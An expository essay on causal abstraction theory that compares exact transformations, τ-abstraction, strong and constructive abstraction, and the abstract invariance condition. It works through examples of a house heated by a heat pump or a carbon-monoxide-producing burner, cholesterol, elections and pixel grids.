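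The paper uses an example to show how hard it is to fill the gap with a general rule. Taxi drivers in a town take 80% of visitors to one restaurant and 10% to each of two others. Some visitors then ask for anywhere but the first. A rule that keeps the old proportions would split them evenly between the other two. But suppose a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, while the rest go to the first on eight trips in nine and to the second on the others. This produces the same observed percentages, yet if each driver keeps to the restaurants they already use, 90% of the visitors who rule out the first will end up at the second.

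Pearl also accepts that obesity is a collection of many factors, for which body mass index is a coarse proxy, and defines the effect of obesity for the whole collection. For cholesterol, the collection is LDL and HDL. An appendix quotes Wikipedia's article on cholesterol as evidence that scientists describe the body by its states and not by the means of changing them. The passage mentions abnormal cholesterol levels and immediately rephrases this as high LDL and low HDL, which a measure of total cholesterol does not distinguish.

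So both sides would have to reject a question that specifies only total cholesterol. Under Hernán's approach, the researcher would name the diet, and under Pearl's, the modeller would name the levels of LDL and HDL. Naming the diet works even if nobody has discovered LDL and HDL. Naming the levels takes more knowledge, but it lets the modeller make predictions about diets that nobody has tried.

The house example differs from the cholesterol case if we treat "heated" as a state that the heaters cause rather than as shorthand for their settings. With carbon monoxide included, "heated" appears in the person's equation for the occupant. Pearl's minimal intervention makes the house warm without changing the burner, so the occupant is well with probability 0.8, as under do(P = 1). That is a reasonable answer to what warmth does by itself. But the calculation requires carbon monoxide, the concept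 that the map leaves out, and it is a poor forecast for someone who asks for heat and gets it from the burner.

### Which actions count as interventions

Even when a variable is well chosen, we still have to decide when a real action has set it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) studies rules for interpreting actions as interventions. A natural rule counts an action as an intervention on a variable if it sets that variable as intended, doesn't change how any other variable depends on its causes, and creates no new dependencies.

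They prove that this rule is circular. An action satisfies it exactly when the results match the model's prediction for the intervention. An action with any other results doesn't count as the intervention, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data.

Their cholesterol example illustrates the circularity. LDL and HDL are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average heart disease score is now 2 × LDL − HDL. In undisturbed data, the average score is half the total. A researcher who thinks the total is the cause will therefore expect a diet that raises the average total by 1 to raise the average score by 0.5. If the diet does this through LDL alone, the score rises by 2. Under the natural rule, the researcher can reply that this diet changed the relation between the total and heart disease, so it was an intervention on both the total and heart disease. The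 researcher can then keep the model, but among diets that shift the two averages, only those that raise LDL and HDL equally count as interventions on the total.

The same defence is available in the house example. Suppose a person's model predicts that the occupant of a heated house will be well two thirds of the time. Running the pump alone keeps every occupant well, so the person could defend the model by refusing to count this as "heating". Anyone who excludes an implementation therefore needs a reason other than its failure to fit the model.

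Jørgensen and colleagues also prove an impossibility result. They list four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- An action that produces exactly the results of an intervention counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
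- An action that creates new dependencies between variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Only the circular rule can satisfy all four, so a rule that allows experiments to refute models must break at least one. For instance, one rule drops the requirement that other relations stay unchanged, but it then allows one action to count as several conflicting interventions. Under this rule, the LDL diet counts as an intervention on the total and refutes the model. The researcher can see this from the total and the disease score, without knowing that LDL exists. Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, doesn't help, because another available diet refutes that model too.

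A different rule counts only the simplest action that achieves the intended setting. This resembles Pearl's minimal intervention and has the same difficulty. In one example, a person can stand in any of three places on the left, two that give a reward and one that gives a penalty. The coarse model predicts a reward two times in three for "go left". If the simplest action is the least specific one, the person picks a place at random and the model is right. If it is the shortest walk, the person always goes to the nearest place, which gives the penalty, and the model is wrong. Whether the model is right therefore depends on how simplicity is measured, which the model doesn't specify.

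Jørgensen and colleagues see a further problem for causal abstraction. Even with an intervention map, someone still has to decide which real actions carry out each low-level intervention, which seems to require a still more detailed model, and so on without end. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where setting a neuron's activation is unambiguous. Replacing the equation for P in the AI's model of the house is equally unambiguous, so whether do(H = 1) is ill-defined in that model has a definite answer once the allowed interventions are fixed. Whether pressing a particular switch in a real house amounts to do(P = 1) is a separate question that can't be answered by comparing the two models.

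## Exact transformations: when a variable can be dropped safely

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a precise standard for when two causal models agree. Each model comes with a set of allowed interventions and a probability distribution over contexts. Given an abstraction map τ, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if there is an intervention map ω, from the allowed low-level interventions to the allowed high-level ones, with three properties:

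- **Surjective:** every allowed high-level intervention has at least one implementation.
- **Order-preserving:** if one low-level intervention extends another, its image extends or equals the other's image.
- **Equal distributions:** for every allowed low-level intervention i, carrying out i and applying τ to the result gives the same distribution over high-level outcomes as carrying out ω(i) in the high-level model.

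One intervention extends another if it sets the same variables to the same values and possibly sets more. For example, do(P = 1, B = 0) extends do(P = 1), and every intervention extends the empty one. The last requirement in symbols is

τ(P_L under i) = P_H under ω(i), for every allowed i.

Under this definition, ω must assign an image to every allowed intervention, so the modeller has to leave any intervention without an image out of the allowed set.

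Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with an election. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, which influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the number of supporters in each group and the winner, but not the individual votes. If the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, ω can map each intervention to itself and the transformation is exact. If somebody could also set the third voter's vote, it would be unclear which high-level intervention this corresponded to.

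*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) calls exact transformation perhaps the first and weakest notion of abstraction in the literature. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), for example, still uses it.

### What the conditions on ω are for

Surjectivity, as mentioned earlier, ties every high-level intervention to something a person could physically do.

Rubenstein and colleagues use two examples to explain why ω must also preserve order. In both, the low-level variables are X₁, X₂ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + noise, and the high-level model keeps only the total Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and the outcome Y₂ = X₃.

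In the first example, X₂ is always the negative of X₁, so the total is always 0 when nobody intervenes. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the total equal X₁, so it varies. Suppose Y₁ in the high-level model varies on its own, just as X₁ does. All the distributions then match if ω sends "do nothing" to do(Y₁ = 0) and do(X₂ = 0) to "do nothing". The probabilities are right, but the untouched low-level system corresponds to an intervention in the high-level model.

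Because ω is surjective and preserves order, it must map the empty low-level intervention to the empty high-level one. Surjectivity means that some low-level intervention i maps to the empty high-level intervention. Since i extends or equals the empty low-level intervention, ω(i) must extend or equal the image of the empty low-level intervention. But ω(i) is empty, and the empty intervention extends or equals only itself, so that image is empty too.

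The second example shows why ω must preserve order as well as send the empty intervention to the empty intervention. X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the total 1, and setting both to 0 makes it 0, so ω sends these interventions to do(Y₁ = 1) and do(Y₁ = 0). The empty intervention maps to the empty intervention, and every distribution matches. But someone who has already set X₂ to 0 can then set X₁ to 0 without undoing anything, whereas in the high-level model they would have to undo the first intervention to change Y₁ from 1 to 0. If ω preserves order, a person can reason about interventions in stages and get consistent answers from both models.

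ω has to preserve order only from the low-level model to the high-level one. If it also had to preserve order in reverse, the high-level model would need a separate intervention for every low-level one. Lorenz and Tull leave order preservation out of their own version. They suggest that it may be more natural to require ω to map two interventions performed in succession to their images performed in succession, a condition that implies order preservation.

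### All implementations must agree

The equality of distributions has an immediate consequence for ill-defined interventions. Suppose ω sends two allowed interventions, i and i′, to the same high-level intervention j. Then

τ(P_L under i) = P_H under j = τ(P_L under i′).

An exact transformation therefore requires all implementations of a high-level intervention to give the same distribution over mapped outcomes. In the house, running the pump alone and running the burner alone have different results, so the transformation cannot be exact if ω sends both to do(H = 1). Better equations for the person's model would not help, because any model gives only one distribution for do(H = 1).

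In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia find it hard to identify any valid consistency condition of this kind, even a weak one, for the coarse variables of everyday talk about causes.

If the person's model has only H and Y, some interventions can't have a high-level image. One is do(B = 0), which switches the burner off and leaves the pump alone. H and Y then both follow the pump, so each equals 1 with probability 0.5. A non-empty high-level intervention can't reproduce this, because it would hold at least one of H and Y constant. The empty intervention can't either, because an undisturbed house is heated with probability 0.6. Exactness therefore requires excluding do(B = 0) from the allowed interventions, even though switching off the burner is a sensible thing to do.

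### Two theorems on dropping variables

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can marginalise two kinds of variable and always get an exact transformation.

The first kind of variable that can be dropped safely is one with no effects on other variables in the model. The modeller deletes its equation, and ω removes it from the interventions. This works even if people intervene on the variable, since nothing else depends on it.

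The second kind is a variable that no allowed intervention changes, in a model without cycles. The modeller substitutes its equation into the equations of its effects, so its noise becomes part of theirs. ω leaves every intervention unchanged. If the variable had several effects, their noise terms become correlated, which the definition allows. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) extends this marginalisation to models with cycles, provided the dropped equations have a unique solution, and shows that it preserves both counterfactuals and the effects of interventions.

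Exact transformations also compose. If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an exact transformation of the third. A modeller can therefore simplify a model in steps and check each step separately.

In the house, carbon monoxide (C) affects the occupant, so the first theorem doesn't cover dropping it. The second does if the allowed interventions set only P, B and Y. Dropping C is then an exact transformation and leaves the three-variable model with Y = P and not B. The first theorem would be enough for someone interested only in the heaters. They could drop Y, which affects nothing, and then C, which would have no remaining effects. This would hold even if people were free to run car engines in the garage.

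### When somebody can set carbon monoxide directly

If we now allow the extractor, do(C = 0), no exact transformation drops C and keeps P, B and Y. None of the three remaining variables is constant, so any ω would again have to map the extractor to the empty intervention. But the extractor raises the probability that the occupant is warm and well to 0.6, and the empty intervention leaves it at 0.4.

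Running the car engine, do(C = 1), is a harder case because it leaves the heaters as they were and makes Y equal 0, just as do(Y = 0) would. An ω that maps do(C = 1) to do(Y = 0), and so labels it "making the occupant unwell", could therefore pass the test. But suppose somebody can also run the engine and move the occupant to a warm hotel, which is do(C = 1, Y = 1). The only possible image of this intervention is do(Y = 1). Order preservation then rules out the relabelling, because do(C = 1, Y = 1) extends do(C = 1) but do(Y = 1) does not extend do(Y = 0).

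Willig, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, offer an alternative for such cases. In a row of dominoes, someone who cares only about the last one may still want to know what happens if somebody holds a middle one upright. Their method, consolidation, replaces the intermediate equations with a single function that takes the interventions as an input. For the house, that function could return Y without reporting C. It would use the value of C if somebody has set one, and B otherwise.

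Consolidation keeps the extractor's effect, but whoever uses the function still has to specify an intervention on C. It saves computation for someone who knows about carbon monoxide, but it doesn't let a person whose vocabulary contains only H and Y express the extractor.

### Merging the heaters is the step that fails

Suppose again that nobody can set C directly, so dropping it is exact. The remaining step is to merge P and B into H. If the merge were also exact, the whole transformation from the AI's model to the person's would be exact. But the merge isn't exact, because H doesn't distinguish the pump from the burner.

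The three-variable model can omit carbon monoxide (C) because it keeps the burner, which determines C. The merge removes that information too. If the person's model included carbon monoxide, H and C together would determine Y, and the merge would lose nothing that matters to the occupant.

Merging is safe in some linear models. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a group of causes and the group of outcomes it affects can each be replaced by their average if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes and interventions set whole groups at a time. For example, if raising one cause by 1 adds 2 to the first outcome and 1 to the second, and raising another by 1 adds nothing to the first and 3 to the second, then raising the average of the two causes by 1 raises the average outcome by 3, however the increase is divided between them. The pump and the burner don't meet the first condition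 because their total effects differ.

All these results depend on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues warn that each of their transformations would stop being exact if the low-level model allowed more interventions. Huang's condition for averages makes this dependence explicit. An intervention on an average is well-defined if and only if every permitted change moves the average outcome by the same multiple of the change it makes in the average cause.

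### A quick test for a proposed high-level model

Every causal model with variables H and Y satisfies the inequality

P(H = h, Y = y) ≤ P(Y = y | do(H = h)).

To see why, suppose that in some context H equals h and Y equals y without intervention. Setting H to h changes nothing, because H already has that value, so Y still equals y. Every context that counts towards the left side therefore counts towards the right side too. The right side may also include contexts in which H has another value without intervention.

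Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state this lower bound together with an upper one. If Y has only two values, y and y′, applying the inequality to y′ gives

P(H = h, Y = y) ≤ P(Y = y | do(H = h)) ≤ 1 − P(H = h, Y = y′).

Without further assumptions, nobody can tighten these bounds.

For an exact transformation, both sides come from the AI's model, the left from the undisturbed distribution and the right from any implementation, so a person can run the test before writing any high-level equations. In the undisturbed house, "heated and well" has probability 0.4 and "heated and not well" has probability 0.2. A causal model of H and Y can therefore match only if heating the house leaves the occupant well with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

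| Way of heating the house | Probability that the occupant is well | Between 0.4 and 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| do(P = 1): pump on, burner left alone | 0.8 | Yes, at the limit |
| do(P = 1, B = 0): pump on, burner off | 1 | No |
| do(P = 0, B = 1): burner on, pump off | 0 | No |
| do(P = 1, B = 1): both on | 0 | No |

For the second row, suppose do(P = 1, B = 0) is the only allowed way to heat the house. Then do(H = 1) has one implementation and one result, so it is well-defined. Yet no causal model of H and Y can match both that result and how the house behaves without intervention.

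The problem arises in the one fifth of houses where the burner is already running. These houses are heated and their occupants are unwell. Setting H to 1 should change nothing in them, but do(P = 1, B = 0) also switches off the burner, so in the person's terms, heating an already heated house makes its occupants well. A well-defined intervention is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an exact transformation.

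The test works only if the allowed set includes the empty intervention, since otherwise the high-level model doesn't have to match the undisturbed house. Even then, a model that passes can still be wrong. Kang and Tian (2012), in *Inequality Constraints in Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, derive similar inequalities for larger models, which researchers can check against a mix of observational and experimental data. These are also necessary conditions but not a complete set, so they can refute a proposed model but not confirm it.

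### Unrelated models that pass

Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is far too permissive. Their first example works for any two models, such as the house and the gas grill. The only allowed intervention in each model is the empty one. One context in each has probability 1, say both heaters off for the house and the meat well done for the grill. If τ maps every state of the house to the grill's state in that context, the distributions match, so the grill is an exact transformation of the house. The same construction in reverse makes the house an exact transformation of the grill.

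Beckers and Halpern argue that a high-level model can be arbitrary in states that no allowed intervention reaches with positive probability. When there are few allowed interventions or few possible contexts, the model is almost unconstrained.

Beckers and Halpern's first answer is the uniform transformation. For fixed τ and ω, every distribution over low-level contexts must have some distribution over high-level contexts that makes the transformation exact. This includes low-level distributions that put all the probability on a single context, where equal distributions means equal outcomes. They prove that a transformation is uniform if and only if each low-level context has a high-level context in which every allowed intervention gives a matching outcome.

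In the house with one pump upstairs and one downstairs, the two pumps match only on average, so no uniform transformation can treat them as the same intervention. Dropping C from the model of the original house is a uniform transformation as long as nobody sets C directly, because the three-variable model gives the right outcome in every context.

Uniformity, as Beckers and Halpern define it, doesn't rule out their example of two unrelated models, although they say it does. Since τ sends every state of the house to the same state of the grill, the grill can keep all its probability on the matching context, whatever the distribution over the house's contexts. They later require τ to be surjective, meaning that every high-level state is the image of some low-level state, and this does exclude the example. Lorenz and Tull build this requirement into their version of exact transformation and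 consider it essential to any notion of abstraction.

### A freely chosen intervention map

The second objection concerns ω. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two binary variables, which one can picture as lamps. In the first model, the second lamp copies the first, and the allowed interventions set the first lamp. In the second model, the lamps are independent, and the allowed interventions set both to the same value. Neither set of interventions includes the empty intervention.

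Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω match "set the first lamp to x" with "set both lamps to x". In either model and in every context, both lamps are in the same state after any allowed intervention. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, even though only one has a causal link. The mismatch is hidden in ω, which pairs setting one lamp with setting both, even though τ maps each lamp to the same lamp in the other model.

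The same freedom can hide the problem in the house. Let the allowed low-level interventions be the empty one and the four settings of both heaters, and define ω as follows:

| Low-level intervention | Image under ω |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Both heaters off | do(H = 0) |
| Pump only | do(H = 1, Y = 1) |
| Burner only, or both heaters | do(H = 1, Y = 0) |

Suppose that in the person's model, an occupant of a heated house is well unless they have bad luck, and an occupant of an unheated house is never well. We pair each context in which the burner runs with a context of bad luck. Every outcome then matches in every context, ω is surjective and preserves order, and τ reaches every combination of H and Y. This makes the mapping for the house a uniform transformation, and so an exact one.

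It passes because do(H = 1) is no longer among the allowed high-level interventions. The person can ask what happens if somebody heats the house and makes the occupant unwell, but not what happens if somebody only heats the house. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a similar move, in which a researcher defends a model of total cholesterol by saying that a diet whose effects don't fit the model also intervened on heart disease.

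So an exact transformation shows that the two models agree under some way of matching their interventions, which may not be the way the person had in mind. Switching on the burner replaces the burner's equation and leaves the occupant's equation alone, so it is wrong to describe it as an intervention on the occupant. In response, Beckers and Halpern derived ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it.

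## Strong abstraction: why an influential variable cannot be dropped

Every intervention restricts a model to some of its states. Switching on the heat pump, for example, rules out every state in which the pump is off. Beckers and Halpern use this fact to derive the intervention map from τ, so the modeller cannot choose it.

### An intervention map derived from τ

To find the image of a low-level intervention, we list every low-level state in which the variables it sets have the values it gives them, and apply τ to each state. The result is a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention permits exactly that set, it is the image. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no image. If S(i) is the set of states that an intervention i permits, then

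ω_τ(i) = j if τ(S(i)) = S(j).

No two high-level interventions permit the same set, so there is never more than one candidate for j.

The model's equations don't restrict the list. It includes states that the intervention would not produce on its own, such as a heated house with clean air and an unwell occupant, because a further intervention could produce them.

Three interventions on the house show how this works:

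- **do(P = 0, B = 1)** runs the burner alone. Every permitted state has H = 1, and Y can be 0 or 1. Those are exactly the states that do(H = 1) permits, so the image is do(H = 1).
- **do(P = 1)** switches on the pump and leaves the burner open. H is 1 either way and Y is open, so the image is again do(H = 1).
- **do(C = 1)** fills the house with carbon monoxide. It leaves P, B and Y open, so τ returns all four combinations of H and Y. Only the empty intervention permits all four, so the image of do(C = 1) is the empty intervention.

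In the person's terms, then, filling the house with carbon monoxide amounts to doing nothing. The same is true of using the extractor, do(C = 0). It is also true of do(P = 0) and do(B = 0), because switching off one heater doesn't determine whether the house is heated, since the other may be on.

An intervention can set each of the four low-level variables to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so there are 81 possible interventions. All 81 have an image. Fifteen of them implement do(H = 1), and the table gives the probability that the occupant is warm and well under each.

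| Heaters | C left alone | C set to 0 | C set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump on, burner left alone | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Burner on, pump left alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pump on, burner off | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burner on, pump off | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In other models, some interventions have no image. In the election example, forcing the third voter to vote yes means the first group of 33 has between 1 and 33 supporters. No high-level intervention matches that range, since each one either fixes the group's total or lets it range from 0 to 33. Setting the votes of all 33 members at once does have an image.

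Deriving ω this way blocks the tricks that let unsuitable models count as exact transformations. Running the pump alone can no longer count as do(H = 1, Y = 1), because do(P = 1, B = 0) doesn't fix Y. In the example with two lamps, τ leaves every state unchanged, so "set the first lamp" maps to itself rather than to "set both". Order preservation also no longer has to be required separately. If one intervention extends another, it permits a subset of the other's states. Its image then permits a subset of the states permitted by the other's image, and so must extend or equal that image.

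### τ-abstraction, strong abstraction and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern define three relations, each stricter than the one before. The high-level model is a **τ-abstraction** of the low-level one if:

- τ is surjective, so every high-level state is the image of some low-level state.
- Each low-level context u has a matching high-level context τ_U(u), and every high-level context is matched by at least one low-level context. For every allowed low-level intervention i, τ(result of i in u) = result of ω_τ(i) in τ_U(u).
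- The allowed high-level interventions are exactly the images of the allowed low-level ones.

A τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation in which τ determines ω and is surjective. Beckers and Halpern use an example to explain why τ must be surjective. They take any model and build a "high-level" version by adding a switch that influences every other variable. The original equations hold when the switch is at 1, and the equations are arbitrary when it is at 0. If τ always returns 1 for the switch, the new model is a uniform transformation of the original, even though it contains more detail, some of it invented.

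A τ-abstraction still depends on which interventions the modeller allows. **Strong abstraction** removes this choice by allowing every low-level intervention that has an image, and it requires every high-level intervention to be the image of at least one low-level intervention. It is therefore a relation between two sets of variables and equations, with no list of allowed interventions and no probabilities.

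A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable depends, through τ, only on its own group of low-level variables, with any leftovers in a separate group. No low-level variable can therefore contribute to two high-level ones. The map for the house has the right form, but a constructive abstraction must also be strong.

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Beckers and Halpern never listed their technical conditions, so it is hard to tell whether these examples refute the conjecture.

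### A variable that τ ignores must make no difference

Suppose τ ignores a variable Z, meaning that changing Z alone never changes what τ returns. Take any low-level intervention i that has an image j and doesn't set Z. Let i₀ and i₁ be i with Z also set to 0 and 1, respectively.

1. The interventions i₀ and i₁ permit the same states apart from the value of Z. Since τ ignores Z, applying τ to either set gives the same high-level states as applying it to the states that i permits. All three interventions therefore have the image j.
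2. Strong abstraction allows all three, so each of them must match j in every context u:

τ(result of i₀ in u) = result of j in τ_U(u) = τ(result of i₁ in u).

So setting Z to a different value does not change any high-level variable in any context. The same argument works if Z has more than two values.

In the house, τ ignores C, and we can take i to be the empty intervention. In the context where the pump runs and the burner doesn't, the occupant is warm and well if nobody intervenes, but not after do(C = 1). The empty intervention and do(C = 1) both map to the empty intervention in the person's model, which gives only one outcome for it in the matching context. So no choice of equations for H and Y can make the person's model a strong abstraction of the AI's.

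The three-variable model that keeps P, B and Y isn't a strong abstraction either, because an intervention on the extractor can change the outcome but still maps to the empty intervention. So merging the heaters isn't the cause of the failure.

The theorem that permits dropping C assumes that no allowed intervention sets C. Strong abstraction rules out this assumption, because an intervention on an ignored variable always has an image. Under strong abstraction, a modeller can ignore only variables that make no difference to the output of τ. One example is the carbon monoxide in the neighbour's flat, in the version of the house where the burner's flue leads next door.

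This conflicts with Beckers and Halpern's own text. They describe the leftover group as variables that are marginalised away, and say that all the examples in Rubenstein and colleagues' paper are constructive abstractions. One of those examples drops a variable that influences others but that nobody sets. By Beckers and Halpern's definitions, that example is not even a strong abstraction.

### Versions that leave ignored variables alone

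Later definitions avoid the conflict by allowing fewer interventions. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define the intervention map only for interventions that set whole groups, excluding the leftover group. Their constructive abstraction therefore permits dropping an influential variable, even though it has the same name as Beckers and Halpern's relation.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. Its three intermediate variables are the first number minus the second, the second minus the first, and the sum of the two, with negative results replaced by 0. The output is half the total of these three. For inputs 5 and 3, the intermediate values are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues marginalise the third variable by feeding the two inputs directly into the output's equation. The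 smaller network computes the same answers. But setting the third variable to 0 in the original network lowers the output to 1 for the same inputs, and the smaller network cannot represent that change.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* restates Beckers and Halpern's definitions with a similar restriction. A footnote says that an intervention on anything other than whole groups has an image only in some "contrived settings", and that omitting such interventions is inconsequential because whole groups already supply an implementation for every high-level intervention. The second point is correct, but the settings are not always contrived. Switching off the gas burner is an ordinary action that sets only part of the group for H, and its image is the empty intervention.

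If we apply this restriction to the house, people can set both heaters together, set Y, do both or do nothing. They can no longer set the car engine or the extractor. But the three ways of setting both heaters with H = 1 still conflict, so the person's model still fails.

### The abstract invariance condition

Strong abstraction compares the results of interventions. The abstract invariance condition is a similar requirement on the equations themselves. As Xia and Bareinboim explain, two low-level values can't map to the same high-level value if their downstream effects differ.

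Their formal version works as follows. Take two low-level states that τ maps to the same high-level state, and fix the background variables. Apply all the low-level equations once to each state, calculating each variable's new value from the old values of its causes. The condition holds if τ maps the two new states to the same high-level state as well. With f for the equations applied together,

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(f(v₁, u)) = τ(f(v₂, u)) for every u.

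If the two states differ only in a variable that τ ignores, the condition requires that this variable not affect the new value of any high-level variable. The proof about ignored variables reached the same conclusion by comparing interventions.

The house violates the condition. Let both states have the pump on, the burner off and the occupant well, with C = 0 in the first and C = 1 in the second. Both map to (H = 1, Y = 1). The equation Y = (P or B) and not C gives Y = 1 for the first state and Y = 0 for the second.

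The condition still fails if we marginalise C beforehand. The equation becomes Y = P and not B. A state with only the pump on and a state with only the burner on both have H = 1, but the new value of Y is 1 for the pump and 0 for the burner. The condition now fails because H merges the two heaters, rather than because τ ignores C. Ignored variables do seem meant to be substituted out first. In the paper's example of a cancer drug given in two doses, a patient's wealth influences whether they take each dose, and τ leaves wealth out. The paper replaces wealth with its own equation before building the high-level model.

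If τ also returned C, the condition would hold for Y, because H and C together determine Y. But the condition would fail for C, because H doesn't determine whether the burner is on. So do(H = 1) would remain ill-defined, because its implementations would give different values of C. The person could at least ask about do(H = 1, C = 0), which always leaves the occupant warm and well.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* also proves that, when interventions set whole groups, a high-level model can reproduce all the low-level model's probabilities for observations, interventions and counterfactuals if and only if the low-level model, or another model with the same probabilities, satisfies the condition.

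When the condition holds, the modeller can write the high-level equations mechanically. For each setting of the high-level variables, the modeller picks any low-level values that map to it, applies the low-level equations and translates the result with τ. The condition guarantees that every choice of low-level values gives the same high-level result. In the house, the result depends on the choice. A modeller who represents H = 1 by the pump alone would write "a heated house has a well occupant", and one who represents it by the burner alone would write the opposite.

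The condition allows some coarse concepts. The same paper gives a cholesterol model in which HDL and LDL are each either high or low. Heart disease has probability 0.9 if only LDL is high and 0.1 in the other three cases. Total cholesterol violates the condition because it merges "only LDL high" with "only HDL high". LDL minus HDL satisfies it because it merges "both high" with "both low", which have the same effect on the heart. For the house, the concept "heated by the pump alone" would also satisfy the condition once C has been marginalised, because it merges three heater settings under "no" and the occupant is unwell in all three.

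Xia and Bareinboim say the condition is hard to meet and hard to check. Researchers generally assume it when they apply an abstraction, but they rarely have the true equations to test it against. Compressing data always loses information, and the condition fails if any of the lost information matters to a later variable. They therefore define "projected abstractions", which still work when the condition fails.

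### High-level interventions that nobody can carry out

Strong abstraction also requires every high-level intervention to have an implementation. The house meets this requirement, but a pixel grid in Beckers and Halpern's paper does not.

The grid has 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each half contains 5,000 pixels, and the two halves share the 2,500 pixels of the upper-left quarter.

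Suppose somebody wants to set the upper count to 3,000 and leave the left count alone. They must fix every pixel in the upper half, because a free pixel would let the upper count vary. But this also fixes the upper-left quarter. If 1,500 of the black pixels are in that quarter, the left count can only be between 1,500 and 4,000. But across all images with an upper count of 3,000, the left count ranges from 500 to 5,000. No way of fixing the upper half allows that whole range, so setting the upper count to 3,000 on its own has no implementation.

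People can still set both counts together by fixing all 7,500 pixels in the upper and left halves. If only those interventions and the empty one are allowed, the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the grid, but not a strong one. Beckers and Halpern point out that a single count of the black pixels across both halves would give a strong abstraction. But that count would no longer distinguish the upper half from the left half, so it would be no use to somebody who cares about both counts separately.

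This problem arises because the two concepts overlap. It would also arise in the house if τ returned both "heated" and "burner on", because nobody could make the house unheated while leaving the burner free to be on or off.

### Is the standard too strict?

The argument for strong abstraction is that a restricted list of interventions can miss a fault. The person's model of the house might agree with the AI's for every intervention on the list, but disagree when somebody leaves a car engine running in the garage. Strong abstraction would have ruled out the person's model in advance, without anyone thinking of car engines. Méloux and colleagues' results also support this argument, since the measures that reliably detected their broken explanations all disturbed the unmapped variables.

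The argument is especially persuasive when the low-level model is a neural network. Models of the weather or an economy often contain variables that nobody will ever set. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, so claims about its structure can face very strict experimental tests. If the AI's model of the house is inside such a network and researchers have located C, they can set it directly. They may still not need the person's model to predict the result. For example, somebody who only wants to choose between heaters may never need to know what happens when C changes on its own.

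The standard also rejects some models that seem good. Suppose both heaters are clean and electric and the model has no carbon monoxide, so that Y = P or B. "Heated" then determines whether the occupant is warm and well, and every setting of the two heaters that gives H = 1 has the same result. Yet the person's model with H and Y is not a strong abstraction. The image of do(P = 0) is the empty intervention, because the other heater might be on. But in the context where only the first heater would have run, switching it off leaves the house cold, while the empty intervention changes nothing.

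In the same house, the number of heaters running does give a strong abstraction. Switching off one heater leaves a count of 0 or 1, and no high-level intervention permits exactly those two values, so do(P = 0) has no image and the standard doesn't test it. The count is more detailed than "heated", but the extra detail doesn't matter to the occupant. The problem is that ω_τ maps an intervention that fixes no high-level variable to "do nothing", even if the intervention changes which values those variables take. A strong abstraction is therefore good evidence that a high-level model is sound, but a failure needs a closer look, because it might come from a concept that merges a safe heater with a dangerous one, or only from switching off one of two harmless heaters.

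According to Lorenz and Tull, researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction suits which situation. They propose an even stricter notion, in which each high-level mechanism must correspond to particular low-level mechanisms, but leave open how often typical examples would meet it.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice, but they think weaker ones suit some applications better. They write that the two requirements that make an abstraction strong are sometimes "too much to ask". In two of their examples, one about the energy of a falling object and one with three binary variables, the high-level model is not a strong abstraction but becomes a τ-abstraction once they disallow certain low-level interventions.

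## Restoring consistency by limiting the allowed interventions

If two models give different results for some interventions, a modeller can restore consistency by excluding enough interventions from the allowed set. But there are several ways to choose which ones to exclude, and in the house example they lead to opposite conclusions about whether heating helps the occupant.

### Fixing the hidden variable

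Beckers and Halpern give an example with three binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each of which copies its own background variable. One can picture two rooms. X₁ is a lamp in the left room, X₂ is a lamp in the right room, and X₃ is a floodlight that lights both. The high-level model has one variable for whether the left room is lit (Y₁) and one for whether the right room is lit (Y₂), and neither affects the other:

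τ(X₁, X₂, X₃) = (X₁ or X₃, X₂ or X₃)

The floodlight contributes to both mapped variables but has no variable of its own in the high-level model.

Switching off the floodlight, do(X₃ = 0), leaves each lamp free to be on or off, so the rooms can still be lit or dark in any combination. Its image is therefore the empty intervention. But if only the floodlight is on, switching it off makes both rooms dark, while the empty intervention leaves them lit.

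The probabilities also disagree. Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are off independently with probabilities a, b and c. Both rooms are dark with probability abc if nobody intervenes, and ab if somebody switches off the floodlight. If each light is off half the time, these are 1/8 and 1/4. The high-level model has only one probability for "do nothing", so it can match both only if the floodlight is never on (c = 1) or one of the lamps is always on.

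So the high-level model is not a strong abstraction, even though every high-level intervention has an implementation. Three low-level interventions have no image: switching off the left lamp, the right lamp, or both, while leaving the floodlight alone. Beckers and Halpern list only switching off both, but the omission doesn't affect their argument.

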